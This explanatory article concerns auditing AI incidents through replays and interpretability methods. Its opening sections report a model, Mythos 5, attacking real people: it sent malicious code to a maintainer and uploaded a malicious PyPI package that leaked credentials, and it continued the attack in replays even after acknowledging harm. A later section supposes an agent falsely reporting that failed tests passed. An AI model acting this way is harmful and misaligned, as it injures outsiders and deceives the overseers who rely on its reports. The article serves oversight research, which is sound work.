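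During the attack the model called its targets "personas", which suggests that it attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had the usual software condense everything so far into a summary. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the responses to its commands. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of added information.

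With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attacking didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

These replays are good evidence that telling the model more about the maintainer would not have stopped the attack, and that an explicit prohibition probably would have. They are weaker evidence about the model's beliefs, because an answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides the model while it works on its task. Every replay also started from a different condensed summary than the original run, because the researchers had replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral wording. The attack continued anyway, so it did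 not depend on those words at that stage.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the answer "simulated". In 90% of responses, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. This one-sidedness supports a general finding about how the model reasons in this setting. Whether such reasoning produced the attack in July is a separate question, and the evidence on it is the model's actions, written reasoning and answers. The experiments behind the paper's main findings changed the text the model read but not its activations.

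To study the attacks more generally, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The 60% and 21% figures count different things, and each applies to a particular set of scenarios. The assessment treats the most serious of the nine transcripts separately from the other eight.

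Anthropic had already used readings of a model's internals to study a similar incident in its own evaluations. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, after a configuration error connected the model to the internet. In July Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew strong claims of this kind because they had rested solely on what Claude said it believed.

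The September investigation restarted the run at two points and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, the stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger evidence. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

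Anthropic examined the model's internals with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. The results were weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Both tools read activations without changing them, and the replays changed only the text, so neither the tools nor the replays show that an internal state caused the upload.

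Another of Anthropic's incidents shows how misleading a single run can be. An internal research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and stopped. In replays, it usually kept attacking. The realisation may well have made it stop that time, but a developer who expected it to stop next time would probably be wrong.

### What to log, and what a log can't restore

To rerun an incident later, an auditor needs a record of:

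- the exact version of the model's weights, and any filters or monitors that could affect the run
- every token the model read or wrote, including hidden instructions and its full reasoning
- the sampling settings and random draws
- every command the model sent to a tool, with the complete response and the time
- the software and hardware that ran the model

Nobody needs to store the activations, because feeding the recorded tokens through the same weights computes them again. This saves a lot of space, since a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer produces 640,000 numbers for each token in its residual stream alone.

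A model's full reasoning is easy to lose. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, Järviniemi and colleagues ran each of their 100 scenarios five times with only a summary of the model's reasoning and once with the complete text. An auditor can count attacks from a summary but can't recompute the activations from it, because it omits tokens that the model's next step depended on.

When the text of a long run exceeds what the model can process, the software replaces the history with a summary and the model continues from that. A log should contain both the summary and the text it replaced, because the replacement can change the model's behaviour. In the PyPI run, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might just before one such replacement, but did so about 40% of the time just after it.

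Developers also have to keep logs for long enough. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents in August 2026, seven months after it happened.

Even a complete log can't return a live website to the state it was in during the run. The PyPI run lasted almost 1,900 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package, one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a company's database, and PyPI removed the package within an hour. Those systems have since changed, and repeating the run on the real internet would mean attacking people again.

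Once the rerun model sends a different request, a simulator has to invent the website's response, and the model may notice. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay findings because they couldn't be confident that it would behave the same in a real test.

An auditor can avoid invented responses by asking only about the model's next action. The recorded context is then complete, and a rerun with one component changed can show whether the model would still have sent the malicious code at that moment, but not whether it would have found another way to attack several hours later.

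## Whether the component carries the content the finding names

Rerunning a model with one component changed can show that the component caused an action. Audit findings usually also name what the component stands for, such as an intention to deceive. That is a separate claim, because the component may have caused the action through other content it carries. Courts face the same problem when someone's conduct caused an accident but the wrongful part of that conduct may not have.

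### The speeding tram

The earlier example of a speeding train and a falling tree comes from a Pennsylvania case about a tram. A motorman was driving through the borough of Sugar Notch in a violent storm when a chestnut tree blew down onto the tram's roof and injured him. He sued the borough for leaving the tree standing. An ordinance limited trams to eight miles an hour, and he had been going considerably faster. The borough argued that his speed was the immediate cause of the injury, because it had brought the tram under the tree just as it fell.

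Berry's exact speed passes the but-for test. But Justice Fell, in *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), called the borough's argument "somewhat sophistical". The tree might just as easily have hit a slow tram, and an even faster one might have got past. The speed might have mattered if the tree had already been lying on the track and Berry had been unable to stop. The borough also argued that the speed had made the injuries worse. Fell thought it might have, but saw no way for a jury to separate the extra injuries from those Berry would have suffered at eight miles an hour.

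The earlier rule for such cases looks only at the negligent aspect of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "aspect cause" version of the but-for test. Wright (2001) argues in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that courts require this version and have clearly rejected the alternative, under which it is enough that the driving as a whole contributed to the harm. The encyclopedia describes the courts as much less consistent than Wright does.

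Auditors have good reason to adopt the rule whatever courts do, because one component often serves several functions. Suppose a component in the toy model adds 0.2 to S when the model is planning to deceive the user and 0.6 when the user has mentioned a deadline. Both conditions hold in this run, and other components add 0.5, so S = 1.3 and the model takes the forbidden action.

| What the auditor removes | S | Forbidden action? |
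|---|---|---|
| The whole component | 0.5 | No |
| Only the part about deception | 1.1 | Yes |
| Only the part about the deadline | 0.7 | No |

The component was a but-for cause of the action, but the plan to deceive was not. If a researcher had labelled the component "deception" and the auditor's only test had been to remove the whole component, the finding would have been wrong in the same way as the borough's argument.

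### "Because of" sex

Courts face a similar question about an employer's reasons in discrimination cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to fire anyone "because of" their sex. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate in Georgia, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided together with two similar cases, the employers argued that firing someone for being gay or transgender was not firing them because of sex.

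The majority disagreed. Justice Gorsuch read "because of" as a but-for test that changes "one thing at a time". Suppose an employer has two equally good employees who are both attracted to men, and fires only the one who is a man. If he had been a woman, he would have kept his job, so his sex was a but-for cause. His attraction to men was also a but-for cause, but one prohibited cause was enough for liability.

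The employers' description of their reason made no difference. Deliberately not learning an applicant's sex would not help an employer either. Gorsuch imagined a form with a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it is still using a rule about race and religion, even if the employer doesn't know which applies to each applicant.

The result of the test depends on what stays the same. The majority changed the man's sex and kept his attraction to men. If we instead keep his attraction to his own sex, he becomes a woman attracted to women, and the employer would fire her too. The employers relied on this equal treatment of gay men and gay women, but the Court held that the statute protects individuals rather than groups. No statute tells an auditor what to keep the same when testing a component, so the auditor has to state that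 choice in the finding.

An auditor can run the *Bostock* comparison on a recruitment model by changing only the applicant's sex. If the decision changes, sex made a difference. This doesn't show that a component labelled "sex" was responsible, because the label may be wrong. That component might mainly respond to career breaks, and one labelled "career break" might mainly separate women from men.

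Labels are guesses about what a component represents. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that a neuron can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on tasks that use it, according to the summary in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

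### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even an intervention on a narrow part of a component can be misleading about what that part represents. A researcher can patch a single direction, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and test whether the model behaves as if one fact had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction to represent the fact.

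They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The information travels through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, so it is disconnected. Because h₂ is always 0, it is dormant, but it would affect the output if something activated it.

Suppose x = 1 and a researcher patches in a value from a run where x = 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the researcher instead patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch raises it by 4 by adding 2 to each number. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.

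The output is identical, but the patch took information from a number that nothing reads and used it to switch on a number that is normally inactive. A researcher looking only at the output would conclude that the network stores x in this direction.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside it to carry the position of the name, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the model's answers.

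They compared it with a direction trained in the residual stream just after layer 8, which all the information at that position has to pass through. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The share of answers that changed to the wrong name is in brackets.

| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
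|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward network, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect anything downstream. Patching the network's whole activation, which includes the trained direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the trained direction represents something the model had learned.

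They also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why an existing method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An auditor can't infer that a layer stores a fact because editing the fact there succeeds.

### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject that name and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information.

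Wu and colleagues' best argument is that even a genuine direction can lose most of its effect in the test that removes the disconnected part. In the tiny network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the h₃ direction has a disconnected part. When they remove it and patch what remains, the output moves only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5. The h₃ direction, which everyone accepts as genuine, therefore keeps 20% of its effect, while the misleading direction keeps 40% by the same arithmetic.

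However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and if we rescale the remaining direction to that length, both directions keep their full effect. With or without this rescaling, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network. It may work better in GPT-2, where far more directions reach the output, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone. The comparison with the whole activation and the experiment with random weights are more persuasive, and this objection doesn't apply to them.

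Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure can exaggerate an effect, because if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference falls by about half but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three patches of this size together would change the answer.

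Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the Eiffel Tower example was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction might carry only the instruction "give the other sentence's answer", which would not show how the model recalls facts. Their objection seems right, and it applies to any audit that searches for a direction and confirms it on the same examples.

The word "illusion" makes the two groups' disagreement sound larger than it is. Both find the position of the name in the residual stream, and neither thinks that the feed-forward network in layer 8 carries it. In an audit, a successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the component carries the content until the auditor has also patched the whole component and tested new examples.

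### Features that depend on the size of the tool

Sparse autoencoders avoid this kind of search because nobody trains their features to produce a particular behaviour. But a researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has, and this choice affects which concepts it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger autoencoders converge on one complete list of basic features.

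"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. It tested whether adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one made the smaller one reconstruct the activations more accurately. Accuracy improved if the added feature contained information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, and fell if the smaller autoencoder already had that information, because the reconstruction then counted it twice.

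Of the 1,536 features in one tool, 657 (43%) had no close match in a smaller tool with 768 features, meaning they pointed in a clearly different direction from everything in it. The exact share depends on a similarity cut-off that the researchers chose after looking at the data. These unmatched features usually improved accuracy, and one of them responded to the phrase "make sure". If a developer reports that no "deception" feature was active during an incident, the reason may be that the tool was too small to have one.

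Larger tools cause a different problem, which is that they may combine properties the model represents separately. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A small tool can learn six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two of them for each object. A larger one can learn nine, such as "blue square", and use only one. Training rewards the tool for using few features at a time, so it may learn the combinations instead.

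To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

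The study covers two fairly small models and no very large sparse autoencoders. Features can still be useful, and the researchers recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing one that suits the task. But an auditor who suppresses the "Einstein" feature may also suppress some of "scientist" and "German", and can't assume that a feature with a one-word label has only one effect.

### Causal abstraction and the swap test

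The methods so far start with a component and ask what it stands for. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed explanation, written as a simple algorithm, and asks whether the network behaves like that algorithm under intervention. Geiger and colleagues develop the general theory. It needs a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and the explanation is exact if this always holds for the interventions considered:

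translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

Researchers check this with a swap test, which they call an interchange intervention. For the name task, it works as follows:

1. Write down the algorithm. Here, it checks whether the repeated name came first or second, then returns the name in the other position.
2. Choose the part of the network that supposedly holds the result of the check.
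3. Take two sentences. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the repeated name came second, so the answer is "Mary". In "Anna and Paul went to the store; Anna gave a drink to", it came first, so the answer is "Paul".
4. Work out what the algorithm would do with the Mary sentence if it used the check from the Anna sentence. The check gives "first", so the algorithm returns the second name in the Mary sentence, "John".
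5. Copy the chosen part of the network's activations from the Anna run into the Mary run, and see whether the network answers "John".
6. Repeat this for many pairs of sentences and record how often the network and the algorithm agree.

The predicted answer, "John", is wrong for the Mary sentence and does not appear in the Anna sentence. If the patch had carried over the other sentence's answer, the network would have output "Paul". If the patch had merely damaged the network, there would have been no particular reason for the output to be "John". Swapping can therefore provide evidence about a component's content that removing the component can't.

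When Wu and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2 small, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 agreed with the algorithm about 70% of the time, and the best one in the feed-forward network agreed about 4% of the time. The best single attention head in layer 8 scored about 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, so the position of the name seems to be spread over many heads. An auditor who named one head as its location would be wrong, even though that head contributes to it.

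### When the mapping does the work

How informative a good score on the swap test is depends on the mapping used. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm.

Suppose every input produces slightly different activations in the network. A complicated enough mapping can use them to identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do next, and pick new activations that make the network give the required answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable. Sutter and colleagues used such mappings to get a perfect score on the name task with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task on their own.

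Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as a single direction. This restriction is sensible, but it assumes that models store concepts linearly, which the swap test doesn't check. Even linear searches can mislead, as the direction in the feed-forward network with random weights showed. Auditors should run the same search on a network with random weights. If it scores nearly as well there, the result is little evidence of what the real model learned.

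A restricted mapping may still allow several explanations. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

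Makelov and colleagues note that if we describe the tiny copying network's three hidden numbers in rotated coordinates, the misleading direction takes over the role of h₃. The network computes exactly the same thing under both descriptions. They think real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix separate parts, such as a feed-forward network and the residual stream.

How much it matters whether the component carries the named content depends on the finding. If two explanations predict the same behaviour under every change a developer might make, the developer can use either. But "the model intended to deceive" and "the model misread the log" have very different implications. If both fit the tests, the auditor has to find an experiment that distinguishes them or report both.

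### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, offer a useful way to describe these problems. Validation asks what changed when researchers intervened. Identification asks why that change supports one mechanism over its rivals. A high score answers only the validation question, and each method needs further assumptions to answer the other:

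| Method | Typical result | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch does not wake a dormant one; the score measures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Steering a feature changes behaviour | The features match the model's own; each stands for one concept and can't be split further; no relevant feature is missing |
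| Causal abstraction | The network often agrees with the algorithm | The match between them survives intervention; the search found a real match, not an accident of training |
| Probing with ablation | Removing the concept changes behaviour | The concept sits in a few neurons or directions; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

The experiments above cast doubt on several of these assumptions. Makelov and colleagues found a patch that activated a dormant pathway, and Leask and colleagues found that some features were missing and others could be split. Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose such assumptions whenever they make causal claims.

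One study examined two sets of papers to see how often researchers state their identification assumptions. The two people who classified the 30 papers in the larger set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They recorded no paper as having a section on its identification assumptions, but they could not have found one in the main text, so their count is poor evidence that the papers lacked one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions at all. Their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

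The smaller set is better evidence because the main text of its papers was searched. None of the 10 papers had a section dedicated to assumptions, although six discussed some. One person classified the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately rather than at random, so we can't use the result to estimate how common the omission is in the field. Still, several influential papers left readers to work out the assumptions themselves. The distinction between validation and identification doesn't depend on the count.

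### Checking a "deception" feature

Suppose an AI agent runs software tests, sees them fail and tells the user that they passed. An auditor using an interpretability tool finds that a feature labelled "deception" was active, and wants to report that the agent made the false statement because it intended to deceive the user.

Suppressing the feature makes such statements much rarer, while suppressing random features of similar size barely changes them. This is good evidence that the feature affects the statements. To find out whether the feature carries deception, the auditor also has to measure neighbouring behaviours, which resemble or often accompany deception but should not depend on an intention to deceive. The table gives two invented sets of results.

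| Behaviour | Normal rate | Suppressed, result A | Suppressed, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tests passed after seeing them fail | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Says the tests passed because a faulty log says so | 90% | 89% | 35% |
| Writes a lying character when asked for a story | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Praises a poor essay to please the user | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Completes an ordinary coding task | 80% | 79% | 78% |

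The first row is the same in both results, so an auditor who measured only the named behaviour couldn't tell them apart. In result B, the agent also makes far fewer honest mistakes, so the feature probably carries something like "announce success", and the auditor should report that instead. Result A fits the original finding much better, because the false statements fell only when the agent had seen the failure.

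Each neighbouring behaviour tests a rival explanation. If lying characters became rarer in stories, the feature might carry the idea of lying, whether or not the model itself was lying. If empty praise became rarer, the feature might carry a wish to please. The wording of the finding determines which behaviours count as neighbours. A change in the stories would be consistent with a finding that the feature represents "the concept of lying", but not with one about the agent's own intention.

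The auditor should also test the feature in the other direction, by copying its value from runs where the agent lied into runs where the agent saw the tests fail and said so. If the feature carries an intention to deceive, this change should make false reports more common, but the same change should not increase praise in runs where the agent responds to poor essays.

The strength of the suppression also matters. Canby and colleagues (2024), whose paper is included in Lin and Liu's survey, treat removing a concept completely and leaving other concepts alone as competing aims. Weak suppression may leave some deception in place, and strong suppression may disturb neighbouring concepts even if the feature is well chosen. The auditor should therefore try several strengths, and should choose the neighbours and the largest acceptable change in each before seeing any results, because it is too easy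 to leave out a neighbour after seeing that it changed.

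## Whether a second auditor would reach the same finding

An auditor who tests a feature labelled "deception" has to choose the prompts, the replacement value, the strength of the intervention and a way to measure the result. Another competent auditor could make different, equally defensible choices and report a different cause. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a research case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results.

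### What courts ask of an expert's method

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The US Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader inquiry into reliability. It told trial judges to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges can weigh these factors differently in each case.

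Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert's evidence to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains in its May report that many courts had left these points to the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore clarified that whoever offers the expert must first persuade the judge that the evidence more likely than not meets these requirements.

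Under this rule, a judge can exclude an expert's testimony even when the method behind it is respectable. An auditor who testified that a feature caused an incident would have to defend both activation patching in general and the particular inputs and replacement value used. An ordinary audit report doesn't need a judge's approval, but its readers have the same reasons to want both defended.

A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that someone offers in court without an expert. It would not affect an auditor who testifies in person, since Rule 702 already covers experts who rely on AI. It could matter if a company submitted an AI-written description of a model's activations without calling an expert to explain it.

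The committee released the proposal for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided not to advance it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

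### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's general logic. A provider might try to do this with a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such documentation would depend on the analyst's choices.

The study uses GPT-2 small and the familiar task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software:

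| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective: the quantity that guides the search for important connections | 7 |
| Ablation method: how to replace the connections left out of the circuit | 7 |
| Corrupted inputs: where some ablation methods get their replacement values | 4 |
| Evaluation metric: how to score a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold: how well a circuit must score | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
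| Random seed: which prompts to sample | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted inputs, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of method and input. Combined with the other choices, these give 18,480 analyses. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every attempt because of an error in the software library that Mahale was testing, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

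Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement for the filing. In the main version, each statement classifies the circuit by where it mostly lies (the model's early, middle or late layers) and by its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits. Mahale also committed to the program and the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

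The main result is a flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. If N analyses produce a statement, and n₁ of them give one statement, n₂ another and so on, the flip rate is

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten analyses split 6, 3 and 1 across three statements. The numerator is 6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 36 and the denominator is 10×9 = 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The share of the most common statement is also 0.6 here, but the two numbers usually differ. With a split of 8 and 2, that share is 0.8 and the flip rate is about 0.36.

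The flip rate in Mahale's experiment was 73.2%. It would have been about 89% if the nine statements had been equally common. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and mostly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that it was sparse and mostly in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

Standardising one choice would not help much. If every analyst used the same evaluation metric, the flip rate would fall to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other six choices would leave it at 70% or more.

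### A rule for accepting a finding

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a finding only if enough of the defensible analyses agree. With a tolerance of α, the rule is

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 10%, nine in ten analyses must give the same statement. Mahale tried tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and agreement of 41.1% falls far short of what any of them requires. Simpler statements failed too. The simplest, written for a person affected by the system's decision, had only two possible versions, and 72.9% of analyses gave the more common one.

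Under the rule, whoever files the finding lists the choices that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each option, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports how many analyses agree. One advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right.

But the filer has a lot of control over the result, because a short list of similar options or a vague statement will produce more agreement. The rule also excludes analyses that produce no circuit. If Mahale had counted those in the total, the most common statement's share would have been 3,107 of 15,840, or about 20%. As written, the rule doesn't require the filer to submit the most common statement, and a regulator would surely want to add that requirement.

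### How much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common statements, which seem to contradict each other about where in the model the computation happens, mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. In 2,067 of the analyses, the circuit had 10,000 edges (connections between components), almost a third of the model's 32,491, so it barely narrows down where the behaviour is computed. These analyses all gave the same statement, which, given the totals, must have been the most common one. They make up about two-thirds of the analyses that gave it.

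Mahale acknowledges the problem and also compares circuits only with others of the same size. This lowers the flip rate to 27.5%, a larger drop than standardising any of the seven choices produces. The rate is 27.1% if the statement names only the layers and omits size. Random circuits of matching sizes had a rate of 42.3% on the main version of the statement, so the discovered circuits carry some information.

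The 27.5% is an average over two different groups. With 5,000 or 10,000 edges, every analysis gave the same statement. At the eight smaller sizes, from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Each of those sizes produced three or four different statements, so if 80% of analyses agreed, the flip rate could be at most about 35%. Seven of the eight were above 42%, so they would fail even at the loosest tolerance. Only the largest circuits, which are also the least informative, clearly pass.

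The study has one author and covers one task on one small, old model. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026. All the search methods belong to one family, and including other defensible methods could increase the disagreement. On the other hand, a careful analyst would reject some of the counted circuits, because options that each have a published source don't always make sense together. The 73.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often two real auditors would disagree. The results at fixed sizes are better evidence that the choice of analysis matters.

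### Could the circuits be equivalent?

The disagreement would matter less if the circuits were different descriptions of one computation, because the flip rate might then only show which of several equivalent circuits each analyst happened to find. Mahale cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures did the same thing, and the previous section gave other examples of non-unique explanations.

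In reply, Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average, but they would agree on some by chance. If two circuits each get 90% of examples right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

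This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they reflect different mechanisms in the model. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is about chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits that are close to guessing will succeed on different examples, and neither explains how the model does the task. Low accuracy does not fully explain the result, because kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. However, those circuits disagreed on only about 8% of examples. A better test would keep only circuits that reproduce the full model's answers, including its mistakes, and check whether they still led to different statements.

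### New data and new wording

Even auditors who make identical choices may use different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this changes the circuit in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. From each original dataset they drew 100 new ones at random, with some examples repeated and others missing, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits by their overlap:

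overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges would share about 72 of them. The average rose to 0.79 with newly generated datasets and was 0.80 with reworded prompts. A dataset with repeated examples contains less information than a fresh one of the same size, which may explain why new data gave more stable circuits than reused data.

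The method's settings mattered more. In one Llama model, some combinations of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit for the same task was below 0.1. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of it may be noise that better methods or more data would remove.

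Many researchers search for circuits with a fast approximation that can misestimate an edge's effect. It moves gradually from the corrupted input to the clean one, measures how sensitive the output is to the edge at each step, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in the edge's activation. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays there, while the sensitivity is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average sensitivity is 1, so the edge scores 1. But its real effect is 2, because the activation changed only while the sensitivity was 2.

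Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this by multiplying each step's sensitivity by the change in that step. They tested four models on three tasks, using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each time. The corrected method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and often more.

The improvement did not extend to new wording. Wu and colleagues studied sentences in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group had a lot in common but shared almost nothing with circuits from the other group. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs when the researchers applied it to another.

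This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for reworded prompts, but Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues also didn't reword the verb task. Averaging over many sentence patterns can produce a stable circuit even if the model handles each pattern differently. An auditor investigating one incident should therefore be wary of a circuit found by averaging over other wordings.

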